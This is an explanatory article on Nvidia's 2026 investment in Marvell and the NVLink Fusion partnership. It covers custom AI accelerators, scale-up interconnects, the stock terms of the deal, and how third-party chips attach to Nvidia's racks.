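# Nvidia's 2026 investment in Marvell and the NVLink Fusion partnership

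## AI accelerators, custom chips and the links between them

On 31 March 2026 Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, disclosed a $2 billion investment in Marvell Technology, which designs AI chips for several of Nvidia's biggest customers. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $2B in Marvell as part of new interconnect partnership* (2026) describes an accompanying partnership to make Marvell's custom chips work with NVLink, the proprietary connection between Nvidia's processors inside a rack of servers. The partnership uses NVLink Fusion, a programme Nvidia announced in May 2025. Cloud companies commission custom chips largely to buy less from Nvidia, so Nvidia is investing in, and providing its connection technology to, a business that developed as an alternative to its own.

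### GPUs and custom accelerators

A neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers in large tables. An ordinary central processor (CPU) has a few dozen versatile cores and works through these tables slowly. An AI accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work on many numbers at once. Companies use accelerators to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (parameters) using large amounts of data, and then to run the trained model for users, which is called inference.

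The best-known accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, and Nvidia and AMD now sell AI versions to anyone. Because a GPU has to suit many buyers, it includes hardware that some of them may never use. Nvidia's specifications for Rubin, its current GPU, list support for numbers ranging from 4-bit, which are precise enough for much of the work in a language model, to 64-bit, which are used in scientific simulation. A company that only serves chatbots still pays for the 64-bit hardware, even though it doesn't need it.

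A custom accelerator, also called an XPU or an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is a chip designed for one customer's workloads, such as Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPU. The customer knows which models the chip will run and can leave out whatever those models do not need, which saves silicon and electricity. But a new design takes years and a great deal of money before the first chip works, and if researchers change how they build models in the meantime, the finished chip may be efficient only for older models. Only a company that will install such chips in enormous numbers can expect to recover the design cost, so most of the customers are hyperscalers, the operators of the largest cloud data centres.

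According to Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell* (2026), the aim of each of Marvell's main customer projects is a chip that is cheaper, more efficient or easier to customise than Nvidia's products. The saving on price comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin, although the firms that help to design and manufacture the custom chip take margins of their own. Hyperscalers also want their own chips so that they do not have to wait for Nvidia to allocate GPUs to them, but this only partly solves the supply problem because the same few factories make both kinds of chip.

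Custom accelerators also give hyperscalers bargaining power. IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia's $2 billion investment in Marvell*, an analysis on the engineering society's blog, argues that data-centre operators have more room to negotiate when they can buy from many companies. The analysis concerns the links between chips, but the same reasoning applies to the chips themselves. A hyperscaler with a workable accelerator of its own can turn down Nvidia's price, which helps it somewhat even if it still buys mostly GPUs.

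### Who designs a custom chip and who makes it

Few hyperscalers take a chip from idea to finished part alone. The customer specifies what calculations the chip must do, how much memory it needs and how much power it may draw. A design house turns that specification into a design a factory can produce. Its engineers design the circuits, add ready-made blocks such as the high-speed inputs and outputs, simulate the whole chip to catch errors, and decide where billions of transistors will sit. A foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan and sometimes Samsung, then manufactures the chip. The division of work between customer and design house varies by project, because a customer with a strong engineering team does more of the design itself.

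Broadcom and Marvell are the dominant design houses for custom chips. Broadcom has worked on Google's TPU for more than a decade and also works on Meta's MTIA accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware. Marvell's largest custom-chip customer is Amazon, whose Trainium accelerator it helps develop. Marvell is also one of several firms working on Microsoft's Maia accelerator, and the same article links it to Google's Axion, which is a CPU, not an accelerator.

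A customer can take the next generation of its chip to a different design house. According to IEEE ComSoc, Marvell's share price swung before the deal because some investors expected Alchip, a smaller rival, to take much of the Amazon business. Marvell (2026) listed several risks with its annual results, including its dependence on a few customers and the chance that those customers would develop their own solutions.

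Marvell, based in Santa Clara, California, sells chips for fibre-optic networks, Ethernet switches and data storage, and also designs custom chips for other companies. In fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 January 2026, its revenue rose 42% to $8.2 billion. Data centres accounted for 74% of revenue in the last quarter. Marvell told investors on its earnings call that, over the full year, data-centre revenue passed $6 billion and the custom business doubled.

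Even after doubling, custom chips brought in only about a quarter of data-centre revenue, while optical interconnect, the parts that carry data between machines as light, brought in about half. Those shares, from the letter to stockholders in Marvell's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), imply custom-chip revenue of roughly $1.5 billion, less than a fifth of the company's sales. Marvell was also expanding its optical business when Nvidia invested. Early in 2026 it completed its purchase of Celestial AI, a start-up that makes optical links for use between and within processors, for $3.25 billion, which could rise to as much as $5.5 billion.

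Marvell owns no large chip factories and relies on outside companies to manufacture, package and test what it designs. It therefore spends much less on property and equipment (about $350 million in fiscal 2026) than on research and development ($2.1 billion).

### Why one model runs on many chips

The largest models do not fit on one accelerator. A model with a trillion parameters, a size Nvidia uses in its own performance comparisons, fills 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory at one byte per parameter. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB, so the parameters alone need four of them. Training needs far more memory because the chips must also store the correction to each parameter and a running record of earlier corrections. One common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 GB for this model. That takes 56 Rubin GPUs before any training data is loaded. Even a model that fit on one chip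 would take far too long to train there.

So engineers divide the model among chips, which have to exchange data constantly. One method cuts each large table of parameters into strips and gives each chip a strip. Each chip computes a partial answer, and the chips must add these answers together before the next layer of the network can start. Large models have dozens of layers, so this happens dozens of times in a single pass.

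Another method suits "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many sub-networks (the experts) and use only a few for each token (a word or part of a word). It places the experts on different chips. In Nvidia's example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, every token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. Any chip may need to send data to any other at any moment, a pattern engineers call all-to-all.

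Data centres use two kinds of network for this traffic. A scale-up network joins the accelerators in one rack, or a few racks, so tightly that software can treat them as one machine. A scale-out network joins many of those machines into a cluster of thousands of chips. It covers longer distances at lower speed, so engineers try to use it for exchanges that can tolerate delay. For instance, several racks may each train a copy of the same model on different data and pool their corrections once per training step. In the Rubin rack, each GPU has 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) of scale-up bandwidth, nearly seven times its 0.45 TB/s of scale-out bandwidth. Nvidia uses NVLink for the scale-up network. For scale-out, it sells InfiniBand, a specialised data-centre network, and Ethernet, the standard that most computer networks use.

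### NVLink and the 72-GPU rack

NVLink began as a direct connection between GPUs, which works for a handful of chips. Wiring 72 GPUs directly to one another would take 71 connections on each chip and 2,556 in all, and each connection would get only a small fraction of the chip's bandwidth. Nvidia instead places switch chips in the rack. Every GPU sends its data to the switches, which forward it to the right destination, so a GPU can use its full bandwidth to communicate with any other.

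The switches also do some arithmetic. When many GPUs need the sum of their partial results, a switch can add the numbers as they pass through and send out only the total, which cuts the traffic each GPU handles.

Nvidia built its Hopper generation of GPUs around groups of eight. In the next generation, Blackwell, the group grew to 72 GPUs, which fill a rack that Nvidia calls NVL72. The current version, Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Vera CPUs.

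| GPU generation | NVLink bandwidth per GPU | Largest group of GPUs | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.9 TB/s | 8 | 7.2 TB/s |
| Blackwell | 1.8 TB/s | 72 | 130 TB/s |
| Rubin | 3 TB/s | 72 | 216 TB/s |

NVLink bandwidth per GPU only doubled between Hopper and Blackwell, but total bandwidth rose eighteenfold because nine times as many GPUs were linked together. A competitor to NVLink therefore has to match the switches and the rack as well as the speed of a single link.

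Readers may also come across two other figures for NVLink's speed. Articles from the time of the Marvell deal, such as Tom's Hardware's, give 1.8 TB/s per GPU, which is the Blackwell figure. For Rubin, Nvidia first announced 3.6 TB/s per GPU and 260 TB/s per rack. It later lowered its bandwidth targets, as Amir (2026) reported at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, in the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus, lists the old and new numbers, which show a cut of about 17% in NVLink bandwidth and no change in the rack's computing power. Rubin's links are therefore about 1.7 times as fast as Blackwell's, rather than twice as fast as Nvidia had promised.

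### What a slow link costs

Suppose one GPU has to send 90 GB to another, a bit less than a third of what a Rubin GPU can hold in memory. NVLink's headline figures count both directions together, so Blackwell's 1.8 TB/s means 900 GB/s each way:

90 GB ÷ 900 GB/s = 0.1 seconds

The usual alternative is PCIe, the general-purpose connection that servers and personal computers use for add-in hardware. A 16-lane link of its fifth generation carries about 64 GB/s each way:

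90 GB ÷ 64 GB/s ≈ 1.4 seconds

The comparison is fair because accelerators have both kinds of connection. The Rubin GPU has a 16-lane fifth-generation PCIe connection to its host computer alongside NVLink (ServeTheHome, 2026). Rubin's NVLink would move the 90 GB in 0.06 seconds, and its scale-out connection would take about 0.4 seconds. All of these figures assume peak rates, and real transfers are somewhat slower.

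A delay of 1.4 seconds adds up when it recurs after every piece of work. If each GPU calculates for 0.4 seconds and then needs the 90 GB before it can continue, the full cycle lasts 0.5 seconds over NVLink and 1.8 seconds over PCIe. The GPU is busy for 80% of the cycle with NVLink and 22% with PCIe. An owner using PCIe would need about 3.6 times as many GPUs to do the same work in the same time.

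Programmers can hide part of the delay by sending the first results while the chip is still calculating the rest. In this example, perfect overlap would eliminate the delay from the NVLink transfer. With PCIe, the transfer alone takes 1.4 seconds, so the GPU would still sit idle for more than 70% of the time. Real workloads also send many small messages instead of one 90 GB block, so latency (the delay before each message arrives) matters as well as bandwidth.

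The same reasoning applies to custom accelerators. A hyperscaler can commission a chip that calculates as fast as a GPU for half the price, but it loses the whole advantage if the chips spend their time waiting for data, so it also needs a scale-up network. Until Nvidia introduced NVLink Fusion, hyperscalers could not use NVLink for their own accelerators. They could develop a private network, as Google did for the TPU, or back an open alternative such as UALink or a version of Ethernet adapted for scale-up.

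## What Nvidia and Marvell agreed in March 2026

Nvidia and Marvell announced their deal in a joint press release, which Marvell (2026) submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the same day. One sentence of the release covers Nvidia's $2 billion investment in Marvell. Most of the rest is about NVLink Fusion, for which Marvell is to supply custom chips and networking that work with Nvidia's systems. The companies also agreed to work together on silicon photonics (optical components made on silicon) and on AI computing in mobile-phone networks.

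### What each company supplies

The companies divided the parts of an AI system between them as follows.

| Part | Supplier | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Custom XPU | Marvell | Trains or runs AI models in place of a GPU |
| Scale-up networking compatible with NVLink Fusion | Marvell | Helps to join the accelerators in a rack |
| NVLink | Nvidia | Carries data between the accelerators |
| Vera | Nvidia | The CPU, which runs general software and hands work to the accelerators |
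| ConnectX | Nvidia | Network card that connects a server to the scale-out network |
| BlueField | Nvidia | Data processing unit (DPU), which takes over networking, storage and security tasks from the CPU |
| Spectrum-X | Nvidia | Ethernet switches for the scale-out network |

Nvidia is also to provide what the companies call "rack-scale AI compute". So Marvell's customer would replace the GPU, the most expensive part of the system, but could buy nearly everything around it from Nvidia. The customer would not have to buy all of it, although Tom's Hardware reported that every NVLink Fusion system needs at least one Nvidia component.

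The companies did not name the networking products Marvell will contribute. "Scale-up networking" could mean switch chips, optical links or the circuits that connect a custom chip to NVLink. NVLink is listed among Nvidia's contributions, so Marvell's products will presumably connect to it or extend it rather than replace it.

The companies also promised that the custom chips would be compatible with Nvidia's GPUs, storage systems and LPUs (language processing units, specialised for running language models). A cloud company could then install racks of its own accelerators next to racks of Nvidia GPUs and run both on the same network.

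### Optical links and mobile networks

The silicon photonics agreement covers "advanced optical interconnect solutions" but does not specify a device. Marvell has several relevant technologies. According to SiliconANGLE, it gained an optical interposer, a silicon base layer that can carry data between the separate pieces of one processor, when it bought Celestial AI. Marvell also makes transceivers that link data centres across a city.

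Marvell has since made a much larger move into optics. In November 2026 it agreed to buy Lumentum, a maker of lasers and optical equipment in which Nvidia had also invested, for $115 billion in shares (Dina, 2026, *Marvell Lumentum acquisition*). Marvell hopes to complete the purchase by the end of 2027. If Nvidia still holds its Lumentum stake when the purchase closes, it should receive more Marvell shares in exchange.

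The mobile part of the deal covers the radio access network (RAN), the antennas and base-station computers that connect phones to an operator's network. Nvidia sells hardware and software for these networks under the name Aerial. Operators can use it, for example, to build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network where they can look for improvements. TelecomTV's *Nvidia bolsters AI infrastructure pitch with $2bn stake in Marvell* explains that "AI-RAN" would have operators put AI hardware at or near their cell sites. The companies want to use Aerial for 5G and 6G. They did not specify which Marvell products would be involved, so this part is closer to a statement of intent than a product plan.

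### What Marvell had already announced in 2025

Some coverage suggested that Marvell was new to NVLink Fusion. Tom's Hardware wrote that Marvell "joins" the programme, and TechRadar's *The inference inflection has arrived* described the $2 billion investment as bringing Marvell into it. The companies encouraged this reading with a headline about Marvell joining forces with Nvidia.

Marvell had been part of the NVLink Fusion programme from the start. On 18 May 2025 Marvell (2025) announced that it would offer NVLink Fusion to its custom-chip customers. In its launch announcement, Nvidia listed Marvell, MediaTek, Alchip, Astera Labs, Synopsys and Cadence as the companies whose NVLink Fusion design services and products were "available now". Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, called the 2026 agreement an "expanded partnership".

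The 2025 announcement already contained the main technical idea. Customers would add a chiplet, a small piece of silicon packaged with the main chip, to their custom accelerator. The chiplet would provide up to 1.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, the same as a Blackwell GPU. Customers could then install their accelerators in Nvidia's racks and connect them through Nvidia's network.

The new deal added Nvidia's investment, the work on photonics and mobile networks, and Marvell's role as a supplier of scale-up networking as well as custom chips. It also named the Nvidia products that would surround a Marvell-designed chip, whereas the 2025 announcement referred more generally to Nvidia's racks and networking. A commentator quoted in Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Makes Equity Investment In Marvell Technology, Deepens NVLink Fusion Partnership* called this "a material escalation". That fairly describes the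 business relationship, but Nvidia did not have to invest to get Marvell's support for NVLink Fusion, since Marvell was offering customers a way to connect their chips to NVLink ten months before Nvidia bought these shares.

### The terms of the investment

Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), the report in which it disclosed the sale to the SEC, shows that Nvidia paid cash for 2,000,000 shares of a new class, Series A convertible preferred stock, at $1,000 each. "Convertible" means that Nvidia can exchange them for Marvell's common stock, the ordinary shares that trade on the Nasdaq exchange. The initial conversion price is about $91.84 per common share:

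$1,000 ÷ $91.8355 ≈ 10.889 common shares for each preferred share

2,000,000 × 10.889 = 21,778,000 common shares in total

The $2 billion purchase was small for Nvidia, equal to less than six days of operating profit. Nvidia's operating profit was $130.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to TelecomTV.

Nvidia's preferred stock doesn't come with a fixed dividend or the right to be paid first if Marvell closes, which are common protections for preferred stockholders. Nvidia receives the dividend it would get if it had already converted its shares to common stock, and it would share equally with common stockholders in a liquidation. It also cannot require Marvell to buy the shares back. Marvell's quarterly dividend in July 2026 was $0.06 per share, or about $1.3 million for Nvidia, so Nvidia's gain or loss on the investment depends almost entirely on Marvell's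 share price.

#### Voting rights

The main difference between the preferred stock and common stock is that Nvidia cannot vote in elections of Marvell's directors. On other matters it has as many votes as it would have after conversion, about 21.8 million. Marvell also needs the consent of the holders of a majority of the preferred stock to change that stock's terms, so Nvidia can veto those changes but not Marvell's business decisions.

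Nvidia does not appear to have used its votes at Marvell's annual meeting in June 2026. Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the meeting gives the same total for each director as for executive pay, the choice of auditor and a stockholder proposal: 710,472,745 votes, including abstentions and shares that brokers could not vote. If Nvidia had voted on the last three matters, their totals should have been about 21.8 million higher. Its votes could not have changed any of the results, since even the closest, the advisory vote on executive pay, passed by 69 million votes.

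Antitrust law probably explains why Nvidia's shares carry no vote for directors. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a company often has to notify the US authorities and wait before it buys a large block of another company's shares that carry such a vote. A buyer of convertible shares without that vote can usually put off the notification until it converts them. This would have allowed Nvidia and Marvell to sign the purchase agreement and complete the sale on the same day, 31 March. The terms bar Nvidia from converting the shares for its own use until any required waiting period has ended.

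#### Limits on resale

Nvidia can sell its stake without first going through that process. The conversion rules in Marvell's *Certificate of Designation of Preferences, Rights and Limitations* (2026), the legal document that created the new shares, set no minimum holding period. If Nvidia sells preferred shares to an unrelated buyer, they convert into common stock immediately before the sale closes. Any that remain unsold two business days after the conversion date turn back into preferred stock. Nvidia can therefore sell its shares gradually without gaining a vote on directors.

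Two other limits may apply. Marvell sold the shares privately without registering them for public trading, and the SEC usually requires buyers of such shares to hold them for six months before selling them on the open market. For Nvidia, that period would have ended around the end of September 2026. The purchase agreement, which Marvell did not attach to its SEC report, could also contain a longer restriction. The certificate refers to a clause in that agreement that can change the conversion ratio, so the agreement does contain terms that affect the shares.

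MarketBeat found that Nvidia's Marvell stake was missing from its 13F, the form on which large US investors report many of their shareholdings each quarter. The form does not cover this class of convertible preferred stock. The stake would appear there if Nvidia converted it and kept the common shares.

#### What the stake became worth

Marvell's share price rose far above Nvidia's conversion price within months. In August 2026, Marvell gave Google a warrant, a right to buy Marvell shares at a fixed price, as part of an agreement on custom chips. The warrant's price was $206.58 a share, 2.25 times what Nvidia had paid. Companies often set a warrant's price close to the current market price. At $206.58, Nvidia's $2 billion stake would have been worth about $4.5 billion.

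This rise is a poor measure of how investors judged the Nvidia deal, because Marvell's business was growing quickly for other reasons. In the quarter it reported on 1 December 2026, revenue was $3.155 billion, up 52% from a year earlier, and data-centre revenue rose 75%, according to TechPowerUp's *Marvell Technology Reports Q3 2027 Financial Results*.

### What the companies did not announce

The March announcement did not name a customer or a specific chip, or give a delivery date. Amazon was an obvious candidate because Marvell helps develop its Trainium accelerator, and TechRadar asked in its headline whether Trainium would be next.

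The companies' later statements about the deal added little. Nvidia gave it one line in its quarterly results in May 2026, mentioning NVLink Fusion and silicon photonics. In a letter to stockholders the same month, Marvell's chief executive wrote that Nvidia's decision to invest "further validates" the company's technology, but again named no customer for the combined products. Marvell's results announcement of 1 December did not mention NVLink Fusion. Eight months after the deal, neither company had identified a resulting chip in these announcements. Chip customers often insist on secrecy, so an undisclosed project could exist.

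The companies did not announce any exclusivity, and each has worked with the other's competitors. Nvidia offers NVLink Fusion through Marvell's rivals, including Alchip and MediaTek. Marvell signed an agreement with Google on 29 July 2026, four months after Nvidia invested, to develop several kinds of chip for use with Google's TPU, including accelerators for inference.

### In what sense Marvell is a rival

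TelecomTV called Marvell "on paper, a rival to Nvidia", and Tom's Hardware described it as a competitor in AI chips. It competes by helping hyperscalers design chips that they can use instead of GPUs. Marvell doesn't sell GPUs or other off-the-shelf AI accelerators itself.

Marvell already had a lot of custom chip work before the deal. It stated in its 2025 *DEF 14A*, a report to stockholders ahead of their annual meeting, that it had custom products in production for all four large US hyperscalers. It had also signed a five-year agreement with Amazon Web Services in December 2024 that included custom AI accelerators. Not all of Marvell's custom chips compete with GPUs. Some, such as storage and network controllers, sit alongside an accelerator, and a hyperscaler may need them whichever accelerator it buys.

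The two companies compete more directly in networking. Marvell sells chips for Ethernet switches, and Nvidia sells complete switches under the Spectrum-X name. Under the March agreement, Nvidia supplies the Ethernet switches.

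## How NVLink Fusion connects another company's chip

NVLink Fusion lets a company either pair its own CPU with Nvidia's GPUs or replace the GPUs with a custom accelerator that exchanges data through Nvidia's switches. The Marvell deal mainly concerns custom accelerators.

The two arrangements use different links with similar names. NVLink-C2C ("chip-to-chip") joins two neighbouring chips, such as a CPU and a GPU on the same circuit board. It is coherent, meaning that when one chip changes data in memory, the hardware stops the other from using an outdated copy. Ordinary NVLink forms the rack's scale-up network. It can connect many chips through switches, as XPU.pub's *Nvidia GB300 board connects CPU and GPUs with NVLink* explains.

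### Another company's CPU beside Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia's own Grace or Vera CPUs run general software in its racks and hand work to the GPUs. NVLink Fusion lets another company license the circuit design for NVLink-C2C, build it into its own CPU and connect that CPU to Nvidia GPUs.

Nvidia says NVLink-C2C runs at 900 GB/s in the Grace generation, about seven times the speed of a 16-lane, fifth-generation PCIe link, counting both directions. The CPU and GPU can also use each other's memory, so a GPU whose memory is full can read data directly from the CPU's memory, which is slower but usually larger. The GPUs still communicate with one another through the NVLink switches, in a network that doesn't include the CPU.

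This arrangement has been used before. IBM put an earlier version of NVLink on its Power9 CPUs and paired them with Nvidia GPUs in Summit and Sierra, two US government supercomputers, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers*. Nvidia opened NVLink-C2C to outside designers in 2022. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion* noted that nobody had publicly announced a chip that used it when Nvidia made the offer part of NVLink Fusion three years later. New CPUs take years to develop, so some could have been in progress.

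### A custom accelerator on the NVLink network

A custom accelerator for NVLink Fusion has at least two pieces of silicon in one package. The compute die does the calculations and connects to the chip's memory. A smaller chiplet from Nvidia handles NVLink. Nvidia's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* (2025), a set of engineering slides, shows how they fit together. If accelerator A needs to send a result to accelerator B, the data takes this route:

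1. A's compute die issues an instruction to write the result to an address in B's memory.
2. The instruction and data cross to the NVLink chiplet over UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express), an open standard for joining pieces of silicon within a package.
3. The chiplet converts them into NVLink packets and sends them along the copper cables that run through the rack.
4. An NVLink switch reads the destination and forwards the packets to B.
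5. B's chiplet converts the packets back and passes them over UCIe to B's compute die, which stores the result.

Reading works in much the same way, except that B sends data back.

Every accelerator is only one switch away from every other. In the Blackwell-generation rack, each of the 72 accelerators has 18 links, one to each of the 18 switch chips. Each link carries 100 GB/s, counting both directions:

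18 links × 100 GB/s = 1.8 TB/s per accelerator

72 links × 100 GB/s = 7.2 TB/s per switch chip

The custom accelerator's designer decides which of its circuits can access the other accelerators' memory. The simpler choice is to allow only the DMA (direct memory access) engines, which copy blocks of data while the processing cores do other work. Giving the cores direct access too takes more work, but it helps with small messages, where setting up a DMA copy can take longer than the copy itself.

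Nvidia's switches can also do arithmetic for custom accelerators, in number formats from 8 to 32 bits. If the accelerators use a format the switches don't support, they would have to convert their results first or add them up themselves.

Nvidia's *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* puts the delay between two accelerators on NVLink at a third of the delay with "off-the-shelf Ethernet". Nvidia did not identify the Ethernet equipment in this comparison, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure.

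### Why Nvidia supplies a chiplet

Press accounts differ on whether Nvidia licenses the accelerator interface or supplies it as a finished part. The Next Platform described the programme as a licence for NVLink port designs. ServeTheHome reported that Nvidia would provide a chiplet rather than license NVLink 5, the generation then in use, for others to implement. ABI Research likewise said that Nvidia licenses the C2C design but keeps the design of the faster link to itself. Nvidia's later technical documents support this version. In them, the company says it provides the "bridge chiplet" between UCIe and NVLink.

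The chiplet includes the very fast serdes that NVLink 5 depends on, so the customer does not have to design or buy them separately. Serdes are the circuits that turn data inside a chip into a stream of signals for a cable. XPU.pub puts the speed of NVLink 5's serdes at 224 gigabits per second and notes that few companies offer serdes that fast. Using the chiplet also means that the customer needs a physical part from Nvidia for every accelerator it makes.

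Because UCIe is an open standard, a company could reuse its compute die with a different chiplet, perhaps one for UALink, the open alternative to NVLink. The swap would still take engineering work. UCIe standardises the connection between the two pieces of silicon, but Nvidia has adapted the messages that cross it to suit NVLink. Either the replacement chiplet would have to support those messages, or the compute die would have to support another set.

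The chiplet also takes up space and power in the package. Nvidia's slides describe this overhead as low but give no figures.

### What the designer still has to build

The customer and its design house, such as Marvell, still design the accelerator's compute die, choose its memory, add the UCIe connection and link the chip to a CPU through NVLink-C2C or PCIe. They also write the driver, which lets the operating system control the chip, and the software that turns an AI model into instructions the chip can run.

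In August 2026 Nvidia also began offering help with the memory. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips on a base die. The memory controller, which manages reading and writing, normally takes up space on the accelerator. Nvidia's version of HBM, called NVHBM, moves the controller into the base die. Compared with standard HBM4E, Nvidia promises up to 30% more bandwidth, 15% lower memory power and up to 25% more space for computing circuits.

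The power saving is modest for a whole data centre. Nvidia estimates that a 1-gigawatt site with 2,000-watt accelerators could fit up to 15,000 more. One gigawatt would run 500,000 such accelerators if nothing else used electricity, so the gain is roughly 3%.

Nvidia's main contribution is everything needed to turn accelerators into a working rack. Without it, the customer would have to find and test a scale-up network, design the trays that hold the chips, and work out power and cooling. *SKT, 엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 결합⋯"소버린 AI 토큰 공급"(종합)* (안, 박 and 권, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Rebellions, a South Korean chip start-up, estimated that reproducing Nvidia's interconnect, switches and rack would take three to four years and a great deal of capital. The executive was announcing a partnership with Nvidia and so had a reason to stress the difficulty, but the estimate is plausible given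 how many separate parts the work involves.

### The rack, layer by layer

The table shows which parts of an NVLink Fusion rack can come from companies other than Nvidia.

| Layer | Nvidia's product | Can another company supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Rubin GPU | Yes, but it needs Nvidia's NVLink chiplet |
| CPU | Vera | Yes |
| Link between CPU and accelerator | NVLink-C2C | Yes, PCIe is an alternative |
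| Scale-up switch | NVLink Switch | No alternative announced |
| Network card and DPU | ConnectX and BlueField | Yes |
| Scale-out switch | Spectrum-X | Yes |
| Rack, power and cooling | MGX design | Yes, several manufacturers build to this design |
| Software that manages the NVLink network | Nvidia's fabric manager | No alternative announced |
| Software that manages the cluster | Mission Control | Probably |

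Nvidia's slides mark the CPU, network card and scale-out switch as "custom" options, but every configuration includes the NVLink Switch. Marvell and Astera Labs have both promised connectivity products for NVLink Fusion, but neither has announced a replacement for Nvidia's switch chip.

MGX is Nvidia's modular rack design, which it has shared through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs. In the 72-accelerator version, 18 compute trays hold four accelerators each, and nine switch trays hold two switch chips each. Other manufacturers supply most of the mechanical parts, including the cold plates, coolant pipes, power shelves and slide rails, and a company with a custom accelerator can use the same suppliers. Nvidia's reference trays rely entirely on liquid cooling, so the building has to support it.

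The entry for Mission Control is less certain than the others. This software monitors a cluster, schedules its work and helps operators find faults. At launch, The Next Platform could not establish whether customers had to use it and presumed that they did. Nvidia's product page now lists it as part of a "modular portfolio", which suggests that customers can choose something else. The software that sets up addresses and routes inside the NVLink network is harder to avoid because the switches depend on it.

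### The licence conditions

At the launch in May 2025, a customer could replace Nvidia's CPU or its GPU, but not both. ServeTheHome considered this a licensing limit, since the CPU does not use the NVLink network and the technology would work without Nvidia's CPU. The Next Platform reported the same restriction and said it was unclear whether customers had to buy Nvidia's network cards and Ethernet switches.

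Nvidia relaxed the restriction within about three months. Its August 2025 slides show custom CPUs and custom accelerators in the same rack, and its technical blog describes "combined custom CPU and custom XPU configurations" with any network card, DPU or scale-out switch. Amazon plans to combine its Trainium4 accelerator with its own Graviton CPUs and network adapters, which the original rule would have prevented.

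By March 2026, Tom's Hardware was describing a looser condition, under which each system must include at least one Nvidia CPU, GPU or switch. This adds almost no restriction for a rack of custom accelerators. The rack already needs Nvidia's switches to use NVLink, so the customer meets the condition even if it buys the CPUs and network cards elsewhere. Nvidia can be flexible about those parts because the design guarantees it some sales.

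Nvidia also decides which companies receive a licence, and there is no sign that this has changed, although it has admitted more kinds of partner. ABI Research described the original CPU option as limited to Arm-based chips, but Nvidia said in September 2026 that NVLink Fusion supported Arm, x86 and RISC-V, the three main CPU families. An accelerator company still depends on Nvidia after it gets a licence, because it has to keep obtaining chiplets.

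These conditions come from Nvidia's public statements and press reports. Individual contracts may contain others, such as minimum purchases or limits on where a customer can use the chiplets.

### What "compatible" means

A chip compatible with NVLink Fusion can exchange data over NVLink and fit into Nvidia's rack, but it cannot run programs written for Nvidia's GPUs.

Most of those programs use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. CUDA turns a program into instructions for the circuits inside an Nvidia GPU. A custom accelerator has different circuits and needs different instructions, so connecting it through NVLink does not enable it to run CUDA programs. According to Nvidia's slides, the customer provides the accelerator's driver and "compute software".

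Nvidia does share its communication software. NCCL (the NVIDIA Collective Communication Library) organises exchanges between accelerators, such as adding up the partial results from 72 chips. It has one software layer for GPUs and another for custom accelerators, so both can use the same methods for choosing routes and combining data. When a model's layer is split across a rack, the customer's software has to make each chip calculate its share, and NCCL can then collect and add the results.

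The remaining work depends on how developers wrote the model. Many use PyTorch, a framework for describing calculations in terms that aren't specific to one chip. If the chip's designer has written good PyTorch support, a PyTorch model may need few changes. If the model relies on hand-written CUDA code for speed, engineers have to rewrite that code for the new chip. NVLink Fusion does not help with either task.

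A system with a custom CPU still has Nvidia GPUs, so it can run CUDA programs and use Nvidia's libraries. Programs that run on the CPU must be built for it, but the GPU code does not change.

### One NVLink network or neighbouring racks

It is less clear whether GPUs and custom accelerators can share a single NVLink domain, the group of chips that the switches join into one machine. Some descriptions imply that they can. Shah (2026) wrote in *Beyond NVLink Fusion* that Marvell's custom chips would connect to the same high-speed fabric as Nvidia's GPUs, and Nvidia's launch blog referred to "hybrid infrastructure" that combined the two. Nvidia's slides label each accelerator position in the rack "Rubin/XPU", which could mean that operators can mix the two or that they must choose one for the whole rack.

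Nvidia's more recent descriptions suggest that custom accelerators and GPUs will sit in separate racks. In August 2026 it said that the chiplet connects all the custom accelerators in a rack into one domain. On its product page, Nvidia once promised that custom accelerators would integrate with GPUs, but a newer version refers to accelerator "systems" that integrate with "GPU rack-scale systems". When the start-up d-Matrix joined the programme in September, Nvidia said that d-Matrix's accelerators would form their own domain and that their racks could work alongside GPU racks. Nvidia has not announced a domain containing both custom accelerators and GPUs, though it has not ruled one out.

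Some useful combinations of GPUs and custom accelerators work with the chips in separate racks. A language model first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of computation, and then generates its answer one token at a time, which depends more on fast memory. In "disaggregated inference", an operator runs these two stages on different machines. For example, a GPU rack could process the prompt and a rack of custom accelerators could generate the answer.

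The first rack has to send its stored results, called the KV cache, to the second. Suppose they take up 9 GB and travel over one scale-out connection running at 1,600 gigabits per second, the speed Nvidia's slides list for its ConnectX-9 network card. That is 200 GB/s each way:

9 GB ÷ 200 GB/s = 0.045 seconds

The user would hardly notice this delay because the transfer happens once per prompt. Splitting each layer of the model between a GPU and a custom accelerator would require an exchange at every layer for every token. The slower network would delay that work, so this approach would need a mixed NVLink domain. Even disaggregated inference takes some preparation, since the two kinds of chip must store the KV cache in compatible formats.

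### How much of it works today

As of early December 2026, no company had publicly shown a custom accelerator running on NVLink in a customer's data centre. The best-known candidate is Trainium4. Amazon expects to put its first large systems using the chip into production in the second half of 2027 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

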